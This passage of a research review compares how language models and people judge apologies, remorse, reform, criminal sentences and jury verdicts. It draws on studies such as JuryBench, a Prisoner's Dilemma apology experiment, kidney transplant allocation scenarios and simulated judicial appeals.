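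Background had a more consistent effect than remorse. In a large majority of models, jurors were more lenient after hearing a defendant whose background suited theirs, and no model showed a significant effect in the other direction. One GPT-5 Mini juror wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion". Conservative jurors also gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones in nearly every model, with or without a statement. A lawyer who rehearsed a defence with such a jury could reach a different conclusion about the value of an apology by changing the jurors' profiles.

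Remorse also seemed to reduce severity more when a statement was emotionally forceful. When Wu let the measures interact, eight of the 20 models showed this pattern and none clearly showed the opposite. The models may treat a flat apology as only an admission, but an emotional one as a reason for sympathy too.

The remorse results are less certain than they appear from the number of decisions. A single lawyer rated the remorse in statements that GPT-5.4 had written to win an acquittal. The regression treats all 12 jurors' responses to a statement as separate observations, although they share one remorse rating, which probably makes small effects look more certain than they are. The version with a statement also told jurors to "especially consider the speech from the defendant", which real jurors may not do.

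A more basic problem with using JuryBench to judge whether models are unforgiving is that its jurors decide guilt in disputed cases and don't pass sentence. When a juror treats "I'm sorry I hit him" as evidence that the defendant hit him, the inference may be right, and it isn't a failure to credit remorse. Wu found that some DeepSeek jurors, in their written reasons, called a speech "remorseful and logical" and chose a lesser charge, while other models' jurors noted that the defendant felt regret but had admitted the act.

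### Did people respond differently?

Wu had people judge only 25 of the 500 cases, all from the easier ones. Twelve Americans without legal training chose a charge, read the defendant's statement and then chose again.

| Same 25 cases | Average statement effect | More lenient verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (most lenient change) | +0.50 | 16% | 6% | 78% |
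| Qwen3 (harshest change) | −0.92 | 11% | 22% | 67% |

People also became slightly harsher after hearing the defendant. The average effect over the 20 models was −0.34, close to the human figure. Twelve models became harsher by a larger amount than people did, and the other eight became harsher by less or became more lenient. This small comparison therefore gives no sign that models in general respond more harshly to defendants' statements than people do.

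People gave harsher verdicts when remorse was stronger, by about 0.17 points per standard deviation, and milder verdicts when emotional appeals were stronger, by about the same amount. Those who explained why they had become harsher most often said that the remorse was evidence of guilt, and a few thought the statement sounded like a performance. The models that credited remorse were therefore more lenient in this respect than the human volunteers.

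Twelve people are far too few to represent American jurors. The choice of cases also clearly matters, since Grok's average effect was +0.31 on the full set but −0.31 on these 25 cases. Nearly all the volunteers described themselves as politically moderate, so Wu couldn't test whether a shared background affected them as it affected the models. The published comparison covers only changes in severity, not whether people or models gave harsher verdicts to begin with.

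In an older simulation, reported in *Automated Social Science* (2024), Manning, Zhu and Horton had a simulated judge set bail in a tax fraud case. Bail rose with the defendant's number of previous convictions, but the effect of remorse was only borderline statistically significant. Bail is mainly meant to ensure that a defendant returns for trial, so a judge might reasonably give remorse little weight. The study did not compare the simulated judge with human judges, and later models may behave differently.

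### Apologies between model agents

In the jury and bail experiments, the models judged someone who had harmed a third party. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a model would cooperate again with another player after being told that the player had harmed it.

The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and try to keep their own penalties low. In the standard version, each gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each can reduce their own penalty by defecting, whatever the other does.

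The researchers told two copies of the same model what had supposedly happened in the last round. Each copy decided whether to send an apology of at most 30 words, saw the other's message, and then chose its next move. The table shows what happened when one player had betrayed a cooperative partner and then apologised.

| Model | The player who apologised then cooperated | The betrayed partner then cooperated |
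|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Only Claude failed to apologise often enough for a comparison. After a Claude player defected, the betrayed partner cooperated 76% of the time if the defector apologised and 46% if it didn't. This suggests that partners gave credit for an apology, but the players chose whether to apologise, so the rounds with apologies may have differed in other ways, such as in what the players had read about earlier rounds.

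Mistral players had good reason to distrust an apology, since the player who apologised defected again about half the time. Gemini players who apologised almost always kept their word, yet their partners trusted them less than half the time, so Gemini was too suspicious of its own copies, at least in this game.

In a second experiment, players could back up an apology by taking over some of their partner's penalty points. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found apologies more sincere when they involved a sacrifice. Gemini seemed to respond in the same way. It apologized 30 times after a betrayal, and the partner cooperated after all eight apologies that came with compensation but defected after 18 of the 22 that didn't.

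The other models didn't follow this pattern. Betrayed GPT-5.5 players cooperated after all 29 compensated apologies, but there was only one without compensation to compare them with. Claude players cooperated after six of 14 compensated apologies, so compensation didn't reliably restore their cooperation. Mistral players offered compensation after every betrayal, and their partners cooperated only once in 30 rounds.

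The size of the transfer may explain part of this. Gemini players transferred an average of 5 points, half of the partner's penalty, while Mistral players transferred 3.5. But the players chose the amounts themselves, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a larger transfer. No people played the game, so it gives no direct evidence on whether models forgive more or less readily than people do. It does show that models from different companies can respond very differently to the same kind of apology.

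### Judging sincerity

A direct comparison would have people and models rate how sincere the same apologies are. The closest example is *An LLM's Apology* (2025), which used GPT-4o to score messages that cancel a plan, partly on how sincere they sounded. The sincerity score also covered whether a message was emotionally aware and sensitive, so a polished message could score well without being believable. Showing whether GPT-4o is more trusting than people would also require human ratings of the same messages.

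The distinction matters to anyone who judges written apologies, such as a moderator reading a banned user's reflections on what they did. A chatbot can now write a full apology in seconds, with an admission, an expression of regret and a promise, so the wording is probably weaker evidence of remorse than it was when Robbennolt ran her bicycle experiment. A judge who scored the wording alone would favour people who use a chatbot or write well over people who feel remorse but express it badly.

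### The missing experiment

A better test would give people and models the same offence with different apologies. Suppose a man reads a colleague's private messages and shows them around the office. Everyone knows that he did it, so an admission adds no evidence of guilt. The story could continue in four ways:

- **No apology.** He says nothing.
- **Partial apology.** He tells her he is sorry that she is upset.
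- **Full apology.** He tells her that he read and shared her messages, that it was wrong and that the fault is entirely his.
- **Full apology and repair.** He says the same, then tells everyone who saw the messages what he did and asks them to delete their copies.

Each person would read one version, and each model would read one version per session. Both would rate how wrong the act was, how much blame and punishment the man deserves, how much remorse he feels and how likely he is to do something similar again. The test would need several offences and several wordings of each apology. A second set of stories could leave unclear whether he did it, to measure how far people and models treat the same apology as an admission.

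The comparison should use the difference between the versions as well as the average ratings. In the invented results below, punishment ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | Punishment without an apology | Punishment after a full apology | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| First model | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Second model | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first model judges the man more harshly than people do in both versions, but the apology softens its judgment as much as it softens theirs. The second model matches people's severity when the man says nothing and is harsher only when he apologises.

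The ratings of remorse would help explain the second model's result. If the model rated the man as less remorseful than people did, it probably didn't treat the apology as sincere, and evidence that he had repaired the harm might change its answer. If it rated him as just as remorseful and still didn't reduce the punishment, it gave remorse less weight than people do, so a more convincing apology would make little difference.

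## Experiments on reform and mixed records

Judging whether a wrongdoer has reformed requires weighing the original wrong against the wrongdoer's later conduct. Psychologists have studied how people combine good and bad deeds since the 1970s. Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing how language models do this, though neither tests it fully.

### How people combine good and bad deeds

In 1974 Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum examined how people judge someone who has done both good and bad things. According to *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the worst deed dominated the overall judgment, and good deeds only partly made up for it. A reputation damaged by an extremely bad deed recovers only after many good ones, if at all.

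Johnson and Ahn (2021), in *Principles of moral accounting*, studied smaller wrongs. They gave online volunteers stories in which someone did harm, such as dropping two pounds of litter, and in some versions also did some good. The volunteers rated the person from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised). Four results matter for reform:

- People blamed the litterer much less if she later picked up two pounds of litter. They still blamed her somewhat, even though she had undone the harm.
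- Picking up four pounds instead of two made little further difference. The first two pounds had an effect of 1.07 standard deviations on blame, and the next two an effect of 0.25.
- People blamed her less for littering and then cleaning up than for cleaning up and then littering.
- Cleaning the neighbourhood where she had littered reduced blame more than cleaning a different city did.

Johnson and Ahn argue that people treat each deed as evidence of character. Someone who cleans up after littering probably feels guilty, while someone who litters after cleaning up may feel entitled to do so. Ratings of character followed the same pattern as ratings of blame. But making amends didn't fully restore a person's character in the volunteers' eyes. They rated a person's character close to zero after a wrong and an equal good deed, while volunteers in another experiment gave an average rating of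 1.60 to people about whom they knew only neutral facts.

People are also slower to notice improvement than decline. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes experiments by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien, including one about an office worker called Barbara, who sometimes holds doors and pays compliments, and sometimes jumps queues and gossips. People decided that she had changed for the worse after only a few bad acts, but they needed many good acts to decide that she had improved. They gave her no extra credit for merely stopping the bad behaviour. *Moral contamination* (2023) reports that a bad ethical record can also make a person's good deeds look less good, while people's view of a bad deed does not depend on the person's record.

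People therefore give real but limited credit for reform. A model that let later good conduct completely cancel an earlier wrong would be more lenient than people are.

### Two acts by one person

Zhang and colleagues built a test called Moral Composition Arena to find out how models judge a person who has done more than one thing. They collected 229 short descriptions of acts and asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two people was morally better, given one act by each. They then combined 20 of the acts into 160 profiles of people who had done two things, and the models compared those in the same way. The models made 29,134 choices in total.

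The researchers converted these choices into ratings using Elo, a scoring system from chess. Every act or profile starts at 1,000 and gains points for each win, with more for beating a higher-rated opponent. The gap between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning. For example, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time.

The sum of the separate ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in ratings of the whole profile, which is mostly consistent with a model simply adding up the acts. But extreme acts counted for more in a profile than their separate ratings predicted.

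The two cases below use acts from the study. The last column gives the average result for all profiles of the same kind.

| | First person | Second person | Models preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great virtue and minor wrong, against two minor virtues | Saved people from deportation by issuing thousands of documents and stopping transports; had drinks during work hours without the boss knowing | Gave a homeless person a spare sandwich; reminded a server about an unpaid bill | First person |
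| Grave wrong and minor virtue, against two minor wrongs | Took bribes as a judge and sent innocent people to jail; gave a homeless person a spare sandwich | Lied to avoid collecting a friend from the airport; had drinks during work hours without the boss knowing | Second person |

In the first case, the single-act ratings add up to almost the same total for both kinds of profile, 2,119 and 2,120 on average, so a judge who only added the ratings would score the profiles almost equally. The models instead gave an average of 1,098 to profiles with a great virtue and a minor wrong, and 1,063 to profiles with two minor virtues. All ten models showed this 35-point lead.

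In the second case, the sandwich does little to offset the judge's corruption, and the judge ranks below someone with two petty faults. This fits the finding in humans that good deeds only partly make up for a bad one. It is weaker evidence that extreme acts get extra weight, because the totals for these two kinds of profile were less closely matched.

The first case fits the human finding less well. If the worst deed always dominated, the rescuer should be judged less favourably, since drinking at work is the only wrong in either record. The models seem to give extra weight to the more extreme act, good or bad. They would then judge someone with a mixed record harshly after a grave offence, but be lenient about small lapses if the person had also done something heroic.

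The 35-point lead held up under several checks, such as grouping the profiles by three people's labels instead of a model's. However, all the profiles drew on the same 20 acts, and different acts might give a larger or smaller lead. Some of the labels are also odd. For example, volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic counted as a minor virtue.

Zhang and colleagues also had 25 people judge ten pairs of profiles. In five pairs, one person's acts were clearly better, and people agreed with the models 91% of the time. In the other five, one person had a great virtue and a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. People sided with the models in 62% of these choices, which is not reliably different from an even split in so small a sample. All ten models favoured the same person in each of these five pairs, so they agreed with each other far more than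 people did, as GPT-4 and other models did about Knobe's chairman. The published comparison doesn't show whether people would have ranked the corrupt judge where the models did.

The test also didn't tell the models which of a person's two acts came first. It presented the acts in random order, so the models couldn't tell a thief who became a rescuer from a rescuer who became a thief. Johnson and Ahn found that the order in which the acts happened matters to people.

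Two acts are also too few to show how much a long run of good conduct would help. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft scores −6 and a small kindness scores 1. After one kindness, a judge who adds the scores puts the thief at −5, and a judge who averages them puts him at −2.5. After three kindnesses, the scores are −3 and −0.75, so blame has fallen by 40% for the adding judge and 70% for the averaging judge. But when every profile contains exactly two acts, adding and averaging always rank people in the same order.

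### A patient who stopped drinking

Unlike the arena, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* includes a change in someone's conduct over time. In this August 2026 study, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce gave 12 models stories about kidney transplants and compared their answers with published answers from people. Seven models answered both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the stories ten times.

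In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. They are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. After the diagnosis, Patient B either stops or carries on. Patient A gets the kidney because of Patient B's behaviour. The models rated how far Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, for the kidney failure and for missing out on the transplant, from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes).

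| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning | Drop if B stopped: people | Drop if B stopped: all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On the first question, the 19 configurations averaged 4.43, almost exactly the human figure. On the other two questions, models without reasoning gave lower ratings than people did, while models with reasoning matched people closely.

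The last two columns are the most direct evidence on reform. Models were less harsh on a patient who had stopped drinking, and the effect was about as large as in people, or slightly larger. For both, stopping hardly changed ratings of responsibility for the drinking itself, and it changed ratings of responsibility for missing the transplant the most. People and models even lowered their ratings for the kidney failure, although giving up drink after the diagnosis can't change what caused the disease. Similarly, people in Robbennolt's bicycle experiment rated the cyclist's earlier riding less harshly after a full apology.

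These figures are averages, and some models gave considerably more credit for stopping than people did. The patient's motive is also ambiguous, since someone with failing kidneys has a strong reason to stop drinking whether or not they regret anything.

### From responsibility to a decision

In a second set of stories, the researchers asked whether the kidney should go to Patient A, to Patient B or to one of them chosen at random. In every story, Patient B had already stopped the behaviour, and a doctor expected no relapse and the same recovery and life expectancy as for Patient A.

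Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B, so most still held Patient B's past behaviour against them, even though Patient B had given it up and would benefit just as much from the transplant. Models chose Patient A in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% without it. Overall, the models decided randomly 82.6% of the time.

The models generally judged the patient responsible but did not use that judgment in their decision, while most people did. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never decided randomly, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but chose Patient B about 20% of the time.

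The models preferred chance partly because they answered questions about all the stories in one long conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Chance was still the most common answer, but the gap would be smaller for a chatbot asked a single question.

The models do not appear to have rewarded the patient for stopping drinking. Those that explained a random choice almost always cited fairness, a reason that applies equally to a patient who is still drinking. No one asked the models to allocate a kidney when the patient was still drinking, so it is unknown whether stopping affects their decisions as well as their ratings.

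### What the patient could have known

The second set of stories also varied what the patients knew when they chose how to live. In one version, they knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. In another, they didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people around them knew. In a third, they didn't know and couldn't easily have found out, and most people around them didn't know either.

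The table shows how strongly people and models agreed with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. The human figures are averages over the three versions, and people's ratings differed by at most 0.61 points between versions.

| Statement | People | Models: patient knew | Models: patient had no easy way to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
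| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| It is B's own fault that B did not get the kidney | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

The models were far more sensitive than people to what the patient could have known. They treated a patient who could easily have found out about the risk much like one who knew, and excused only the patient who had no easy way to find out. When someone had wrongly told a patient that the behaviour was safe, the models excused the patient about equally whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. They also chose Patient A less often when the patients had no easy way to know of the risk (7.5% of the time) than when the patients had known (24.2%).

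Malle's theory of blame would predict roughly this for a harm that someone couldn't foresee. Hosseini and colleagues compare this pattern to informed consent, the medical ethics principle that a choice counts as someone's own only if they understood the risks, and call the models' approach more "textbook" than people's.

The human ratings are more surprising, because belief influenced blame more than any other factor in Cushman's experiments. This may be because the patients were unaware only of the risk to their kidneys. People may have assumed that anyone who smokes or abuses drugs knows it is unhealthy, and held the patient responsible for taking that risk. If so, the models may have taken the stated ignorance more literally than people did, but the study didn't test this.

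The table also shows that the models' answers depended on whether the question was about responsibility or fault. When the patient had known the risk, the models' responsibility ratings were close to people's or higher, but their fault ratings were about a point below the human average. The ambiguity of "responsible" may be part of the reason, but the statement about fault was also about a different thing, being denied the kidney. Anyone who thought that decision unfair would naturally deny that it was the patient's own fault, however much they blamed the patient for smoking. So the low rating doesn't show that the models blamed the patient less for smoking.

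### Equal treatment or trained caution?

The models may have left the decision to chance because they were applying the principle that patients with equal needs and prospects should have equal chances, whatever they did in the past. Or they may have learned in training to avoid answers that look discriminatory, since developers fine-tune models on human ratings and raters tend to mark down answers that seem biased.

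Hosseini and colleagues accept that such training probably contributes, but argue that it can't explain everything. They point first to the unfairness ratings, which averaged 5.6 out of 7 for the models and 3.9 for people. A model that was only avoiding controversy could have given a neutral answer. But training against discrimination could easily teach a model to call unequal treatment unfair.

They also reworded the third option for five models:

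| Third option | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The models chose the option more often when it gave both patients an equal chance than when it meant giving no answer, which supports the idea that they were following a principle. But when giving no answer was the only alternative to picking a patient, they still did so in most cases, so reluctance to decide may also play a part. In an earlier kidney study by the same three researchers and a colleague, the patients differed in age, health or number of dependants, and models rarely opted for a coin toss, so the reluctance isn't general.

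The models' written reasoning offers a third kind of evidence. The researchers collected 450 explanations from five configurations. In 279 cases, the model rated the patient highly responsible and still decided randomly. Of those explanations, 97% acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside, so the models had clearly not overlooked the patient's past. But a program sorted the explanations by keywords, and almost any argument for a random choice will mention fairness. Two of the five configurations also supplied explanations written on request instead of their internal reasoning.

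Extended reasoning made models rate the patient as more responsible, while random choices rose from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment that reasoning strengthens. The increase in random choices came mainly from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The other five chose Patient A no more than 5% of the time with or without reasoning, so their choices had little room to change.

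This evidence makes it unlikely that the models failed to connect responsibility with the decision. It doesn't show where their principle of equal treatment came from. A model can learn that principle through training against discrimination, so the two explanations are compatible. Separating them would require giving the same stories to a model before and after fine-tuning.

Some models used past behaviour when it affected the outcome of treatment. In stories about hip replacements, smoking didn't cause the illness but made infection after surgery more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of these cases, but always decided randomly in the kidney stories. This fits a distinction between punishing someone for the past and predicting what will happen next. But the difference between the kinds of treatment was not reliable across all the models, and there were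 no human answers for comparison.

### Lenient compared with whom?

Most of the models were more lenient towards the patient with the unhealthy past than the people in the kidney study were. Medical rules are closer to the models' position. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* (Everett, Maslen and colleagues, 2021) reports that two government committees in Norway rejected personal responsibility as a ground for priority. Under official guidance in the British health service, lifestyle should not unjustifiably put a patient at a disadvantage.

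Doctors don't all agree with these rules. Everett and colleagues asked 428 British and 1,141 Norwegian doctors about cases such as whether a single liver should go to a drinker who had been sober for a year or to a patient whose liver disease had another cause. A large proportion in both countries supported considering patients' responsibility for their illness, especially when treating one patient meant turning another away. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* describes focus groups in which some members of the public thought patients who had neglected their health were less deserving, while others wanted to give them a second chance. A model that decides randomly therefore differs from the majority in one survey, but agrees with official policy and with a substantial minority of people.

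A more important limit of the study as evidence about redemption is that Patient B harmed nobody else. No victim could forgive Patient B or demand repair, and refusing the transplant isn't meant as a punishment. In the game with unfair splits, where one player had taken advantage of another, models punished more often than people did. Models that gave a former drinker an equal chance of a kidney might be much less generous to a former thief.

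## Comparisons with judges, jurors and parole decisions

Courts and parole boards follow rules when they decide what happens to people who have harmed someone. A juror is supposed to acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if reasonable doubt remains. A judge is supposed to follow precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question, whatever she feels about the defendant. So when a model and a judge disagree, the model may be harsher or more lenient than the judge, or it may be following the rules more closely.

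### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal, based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge chose whether to uphold a conviction. The researchers varied two things:

- **Precedent.** An earlier ruling either supported the lower court's decision or went against it.
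- **Sympathy.** The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, through details with no legal relevance.

This two-by-two design produces four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one. Comparing all the judges who had a supportive ruling with all those who had a contrary one shows the effect of precedent. Both groups include judges who saw a sympathetic defendant and judges who saw an unsympathetic one, so sympathy shouldn't distort the comparison. Grouping the same judges by which defendant they saw shows the effect of sympathy.

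Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) gave the same appeal to 91 law students, and *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave it to GPT-4o. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) tested judges in seven countries on a similar appeal. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) used a car accident case instead.

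| Who decided | Case | Effect of precedent or law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | War crimes | None detectable | Strong |
| 91 US law students | War crimes | Strong | Not strong |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strong | None clear |
| 299 judges in seven countries | War crimes | Barely detectable | Probably larger than that of precedent |
| 61 US federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None found |

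GPT-4o decided like the students and unlike the judges. Whether this makes it harsher or more lenient depends on the defendant, because a judge who ignores sympathy is harsher than her colleagues toward defendants they pity and more lenient toward those they dislike.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but nothing worked. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, GPT-4o treated the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant even when it acknowledged them.

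They regard this as a defect, arguing in passages quoted in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. But the judges never gave the defendant's character as a reason, so it is hard to tell whether they departed from the rule wisely or out of bias. The car accident study also suggests that sympathy doesn't sway judges in every kind of case. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says "I will hold my nose and do it" if the law compels her to create a bad precedent.

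Somewhat newer models are rigid too. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in each case. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Unlike Posner and Saran, Katz and Zamir found that asking models to consider sympathy or to predict judges' decisions made them slightly less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. A model's leniency in such cases may therefore depend less on its values than on whether the instructions mention law or justice.

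This rigidity can be harsh when the rules favour the stronger side. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes contract experiments in which people sometimes gave up a right or shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as the right thing to do.

Following rules closely also has advantages. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes another experiment, in which judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time.

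### Prison sentences

Two studies from the University of Haifa compare models' sentences with those imposed by courts. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) used real criminal cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts', were about as severe, and varied little between runs and between models. An earlier study, *AI in terrorism sentencing*, likewise found that models predicted sentences close to those Israeli courts imposed for attempted murder, though the models had trouble with details particular to each case.

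On real cases, models were neither clearly harsher nor clearly more lenient. But the first study is a pilot, and Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted its data in October 2024, so its models are at least two years old. The task was also to predict sentences, and a model's prediction may differ from the sentence it would recommend, just as a defence lawyer can predict a severe court's sentences accurately and still think them too long.

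In the second study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. It concedes that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that models that do better on this measure are closer to any plausible correct answer.

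That doesn't follow. Suppose five judges sentence the same man to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 years, an average of 5. Two computer programs also sentence him without reading the file. One always answers 6 years and the other always 4.

| | Sentence in years | Distance from the judges' average | Distance from the correct sentence, if that is 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 2 on average | 3 on average |
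| First program | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Second program | 4 | 1 | 4 |

One program is a year harsher than the average judge and the other is a year more lenient, yet both are closer to the average than four of the five judges are. Any fixed answer between 3 and 7 years would also be closer to it than the judges are on average. The measure therefore favors consistent answers near the middle and can't show whether a model is harsh.

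If the correct sentence is 8 years, the second program is further from it than the judges typically are, even though it is closer to their average. The study's argument holds for an answer exactly at the judges' average, which is never further from the correct sentence than the judges' own answers are on average. It doesn't hold for every answer close to that average. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge, so if all five judges are too hard on poor defendants, their average is too.

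The study does show that the models were more uniform. Some of that is unsurprising, since repeated runs of one model are not separate judges. A court that used a single model would still treat similar cases more alike, which is a benefit if the model's sentences are about right. However, uniformity isn't guaranteed. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models on 177,100 sets of case facts and found inconsistent and biased decisions. Larger or newer models were not significantly fairer.

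### Jurors in a sexual assault trial

A juror has to judge how likely the defendant is to be guilty, and then whether that is likely enough to convict. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both judgments. They gave each model an eight-page transcript of an invented trial in 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and how long the accuser had waited to report him (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged each version 32 times. The human jurors used for comparison were 752 university students from an earlier study, as *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* explains.

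| | Average probability of guilt | Standard deviation | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58.8% | 22 to 32 points, depending on the version | 49% |
| Three models | 63.6% | 12 points | 21% |

The models rated the man more likely to be guilty than the students did, yet convicted him less than half as often. They therefore look harsher than the students in the first column but more lenient in the last.

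The models probably convicted less often than the students because they had a higher threshold for conviction. About half of the students convicted, so their threshold was probably near their average rating of about 59%. If the models' ratings roughly follow a bell curve, their conviction rate of 21% implies a threshold of about 74%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is well above 59%, so the models' threshold was probably closer to the legal standard than the students' was.

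Claude accounts for much of the low conviction rate. The article reports no clear difference between the models' verdicts, but its regression coefficients imply that Claude's odds of convicting were about a fiftieth of o1's. If Claude almost never convicted, the other two models must have convicted a little over 30% of the time, still well below the students' 49%. The models answered nine questions before giving their verdicts, about things like the accuser's credibility, but these don't explain the gap between the models and the students. In a pilot without the questions, GPT-4o and Claude convicted only 26% of the time.

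The models were more lenient towards some defendants than others. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of conviction by 18. The odds were 1.6 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, and 1.25 times as high for dentists as for landscapers. The students were also harsher on White defendants and on men with several accusers, but the man's job made little difference to them. When o1 compared a dentist and a landscaper side by side, it picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty, which reversed the pattern found when models judged one man at a time.

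UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) describes a demonstration in which three AI systems, including Grok, also acquitted a teenager whom a judge had convicted in the real case. The systems found that the evidence proved he was present at the crime but not that he shared the criminal intent. An appeal court upheld the real conviction. One case can't establish a tendency, and Harrington and Stillwell's *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* lists hidden system instructions among the possible reasons why simulated jurors differ from people. Both tests, like JuryBench, involved disputed guilt, so they offer little evidence about punishment.

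### Sympathy for the victim

A court can also sympathize with the victim. People tend to see victims as more moral than otherwise identical people who haven't been harmed, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. Sierra Liu (2026) tested five models for this effect in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*. In one story, Lucia is studying with classmates when one of them, Ariana, borrows her iPad and either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, and the models rated her trustworthiness and moral character from 1 to 9.

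Liu also tested for a halo effect, in which a person's prestige influences an unrelated judgment. The models chose a prison sentence for either a doctor or a receptionist who stole from patients. In earlier research, people gave the higher-status offender a *longer* sentence.

| | Increase in Lucia's rating when she is a victim | Doctor's sentence compared with the receptionist's |
|---|---|---|
| People, in earlier studies | 0.5 points | 8 months longer |
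| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 2 months longer |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1 month shorter |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 13 months longer |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | No usable answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3 months shorter |

On average, being a victim raised Lucia's rating about twice as much among the models as among people. This could make models harsher towards offenders. One theory is that people think better of victims because doing so motivates them to help the victim and punish the offender. But the models rated only Lucia, so it is unknown whether models that rated her more highly would also have punished Ariana more.

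Liu also concludes that models, unlike people, don't rate a sexual assault victim less favorably for having first consented to some intimacy. The evidence for this is very weak. Most models often refused to answer, and only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both kinds of victim. All of these ratings were 9.0, the top of the scale, so they couldn't show a preference for one kind of victim over the other.

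These results also suggest that models are not always more uniform than people. When the models rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to impose a death sentence, their answers ranged from 3 to 9. In an employment discrimination case, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. All the human figures come from other studies with different stories, and each model answered each prompt only about ten times, so small differences between models and people mean little.

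### Parole

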